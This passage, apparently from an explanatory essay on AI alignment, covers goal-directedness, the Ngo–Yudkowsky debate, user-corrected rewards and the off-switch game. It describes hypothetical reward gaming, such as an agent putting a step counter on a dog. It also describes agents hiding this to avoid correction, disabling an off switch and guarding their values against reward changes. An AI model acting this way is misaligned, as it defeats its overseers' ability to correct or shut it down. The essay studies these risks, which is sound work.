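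Grace imagines a housekeeping robot made from a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north." It could reliably tidy the house without ever searching for new ways to do so, and nothing in its design would push it to become more single-minded. The desert ant that runs away from its own nest entrance is a similar example in nature. Grace suspects that buyers would often prefer such a system, for the same reason employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in ways nobody foresaw.

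Time matters in Grace's argument, as it did in the coffee calculation. Someone who cares most about winning the timed chess game they are playing shouldn't spend that time making money to invest in better chess. People rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so Grace sees limited commercial reason to train systems that do.

In a scenario where her doubts about goal-directed systems prove right, demand is mostly for programs like GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without pursuing a goal. That part of the scenario is out of date, because companies have since built many systems that work towards a goal for hours. Her distinction between pursuing a goal and maximising it still holds, since a system can spend a day trying to fix a program without having any plan for the next day.

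### Red cars and blue cars

Bounded services and reflexes may be enough to tidy a house, but perhaps not to cure a disease. The AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in September 2021. They agreed that AI could become dangerous, but disagreed about how much could be done before it did. Ngo thought people might build systems that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less inclined to pursue goals in it.

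Yudkowsky replied that nobody can train a system to be very good at driving red cars but unable to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. Similarly, he suspected that solving hard intellectual problems and acting effectively in the world overlap more than people realise. For example, human mathematicians prove theorems with brains that evolved for making hand axes and dealing with other humans.

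This claim about transfer resembles the defense of the pebble collector example, that a cart for pebbles can also carry driftwood, and it is open to the same doubts. The Go program KataGo, for example, trained against many rings of stones and still lost to slightly different ones.

Ngo offered theorem-proving as a task that might stay separate from general intelligence, and Yudkowsky partly agreed. He thought it plausible, though not certain, that a system could prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by combining a vast number of shallow patterns with a deep search. He considered science harder to separate, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and often plan experiments to tell them apart. People also have to understand and judge the results.

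Ngo thought these things came in degrees. An agent trained on experiments that last a few days might be excellent at them but lose track of its work after a month, because its training had not rewarded a longer memory. Yudkowsky mentioned a language model that was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens, or pieces of text, and could then handle about 4,000. Abilities can extend beyond the training that produced them, though the blind navigators and the food-finding programs show that they may also fall short.

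Yudkowsky said that people who don't know what two abilities have in common will imagine that they are easy to separate. Ngo answered that people who don't know how abilities work will also tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky accepted this, and added that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would expect anything that can see to hear as well. The history of chess supports Ngo's point. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts from the observation that AI has met several grand challenges with far less generality than people expected.

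*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a fictionalised account of a real conversation about the debate, argues that most plans that would cure cancer involve gaining power in ways that harm people. Ngo made the disagreement more precise in a comment that replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open problem in mathematics), founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form each time. Ngo was willing to grant it for taking over the galaxy, but it clearly fails for chess. Anyone who uses it about cancer therefore has to explain why curing cancer is more like taking over the galaxy than like winning at chess.

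One reply to him was that tasks become dangerous when they are both difficult and entangled with the real world. A program that has to outwit business competitors is not far from being able to outwit people in general. This fits the fact that persuasion is useful to the pebble collector on its beach but not to AlphaZero on its board. But as Ngo answered, it leaves open how difficult or how entangled a task has to be.

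Progress in mathematics since then has not settled the matter. AlphaProof, which proves theorems and does little else, is the kind of system both men thought possible. The language models that reached gold-medal level in the Mathematical Olympiad can also write software and hold conversations, which looks more like Yudkowsky's red and blue cars. But their developers trained them on human writing and many kinds of task, so their breadth doesn't show that the other abilities came from learning mathematics.

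### Correcting the reward along the way

Even if training on one reward produced a broadly capable agent, its designers would still have to get it to do what they wanted. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton propose doing this with a reward that the user's feedback keeps correcting.

An agent that helps a user get fitter might at first be rewarded for the user's daily step count. It could then find that the count rises fastest when the dog wears the step counter. When the user complains, the neural network that calculates the reward learns to give more weight to heart rate, and the agent has to find a better approach. In this way, a small amount of feedback can guide a large amount of learning.

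Silver and Sutton also say this would protect against the paperclip maker. If a system started to make too many paperclips, people would show concern, and the reward could change before it used up the Earth's resources.

Byrnes, who gave the earlier example of the bird learning to sing, replied in 2025 that the plan would not work for very capable agents. He agrees that people can now watch a system, notice what it does wrong and correct the reward, and he expects this to keep working for some time. It stops working when the agent can foresee the correction. An agent trying to raise the step count will raise it less if the user complains and the reward is corrected, so it has a reason to hide the dog. The complaint, like the off switch in the coffee example, would get in the way of the agent's goal.

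Byrnes also argues that choosing flexibly among rewards doesn't help if all of them are bad. Heart rate, sleep and exam results can all be improved in ways the user would hate, such as forcing the user to exercise. A network that combines a hundred such measurements can produce many different rewards, but he sees no reason to think any of them would make a powerful agent care about the user.

The agent also may not aim at the reward. Many people avoid addictive drugs because they know that taking them would change what they want. Their brains would register the drug as rewarding, but they act on the values they have now. An agent might likewise come to value something that accompanied reward during training, and then protect that value against later changes to the reward.

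Byrnes considers making the reward short-term, so that the agent optimizes only for the user's fitness over the next hour. He grants that this might reduce the danger, as Grace's timed chess game would suggest, but it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton hope for. He thinks that a good solution probably exists, perhaps one modelled on whatever makes people care about each other, but that nobody yet knows how that works in the brain.

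He supports his claim that every mixture of measurements would be dangerous with examples, but he doesn't prove it. The claim also assumes an agent that plans far ahead and pursues its aim relentlessly, an assumption that Grace and Drexler question. Silver and Sutton can't easily reject that assumption, though, because they want to build agents that plan over long periods and find strategies people have not thought of. Their answer to the paperclip problem works only if such an agent lets people change its reward.

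Russell's answer to the coffee problem is a robot that is unsure what its owner wants. Suppose it assigns a 60 per cent chance to fetching coffee now being worth 10 points to her, and a 40 per cent chance to its being worth −20, perhaps because the machine would wake the baby. If it disables the switch and goes ahead, its expected score is −2. If it does nothing, it gets 0. If it leaves the switch working and she stops it whenever the coffee would be a mistake, its expected score is 6. The off switch is useful to this robot because her decision to press it provides information that the robot lacks.

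Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues analysed this situation in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). The robot's reason for leaving the switch alone depends on its uncertainty and on its trust in her judgement. If it became certain that coffee was worth 10 points, the switch could only hinder it. If it thought she often pressed the switch by mistake, it might also do better without the switch.
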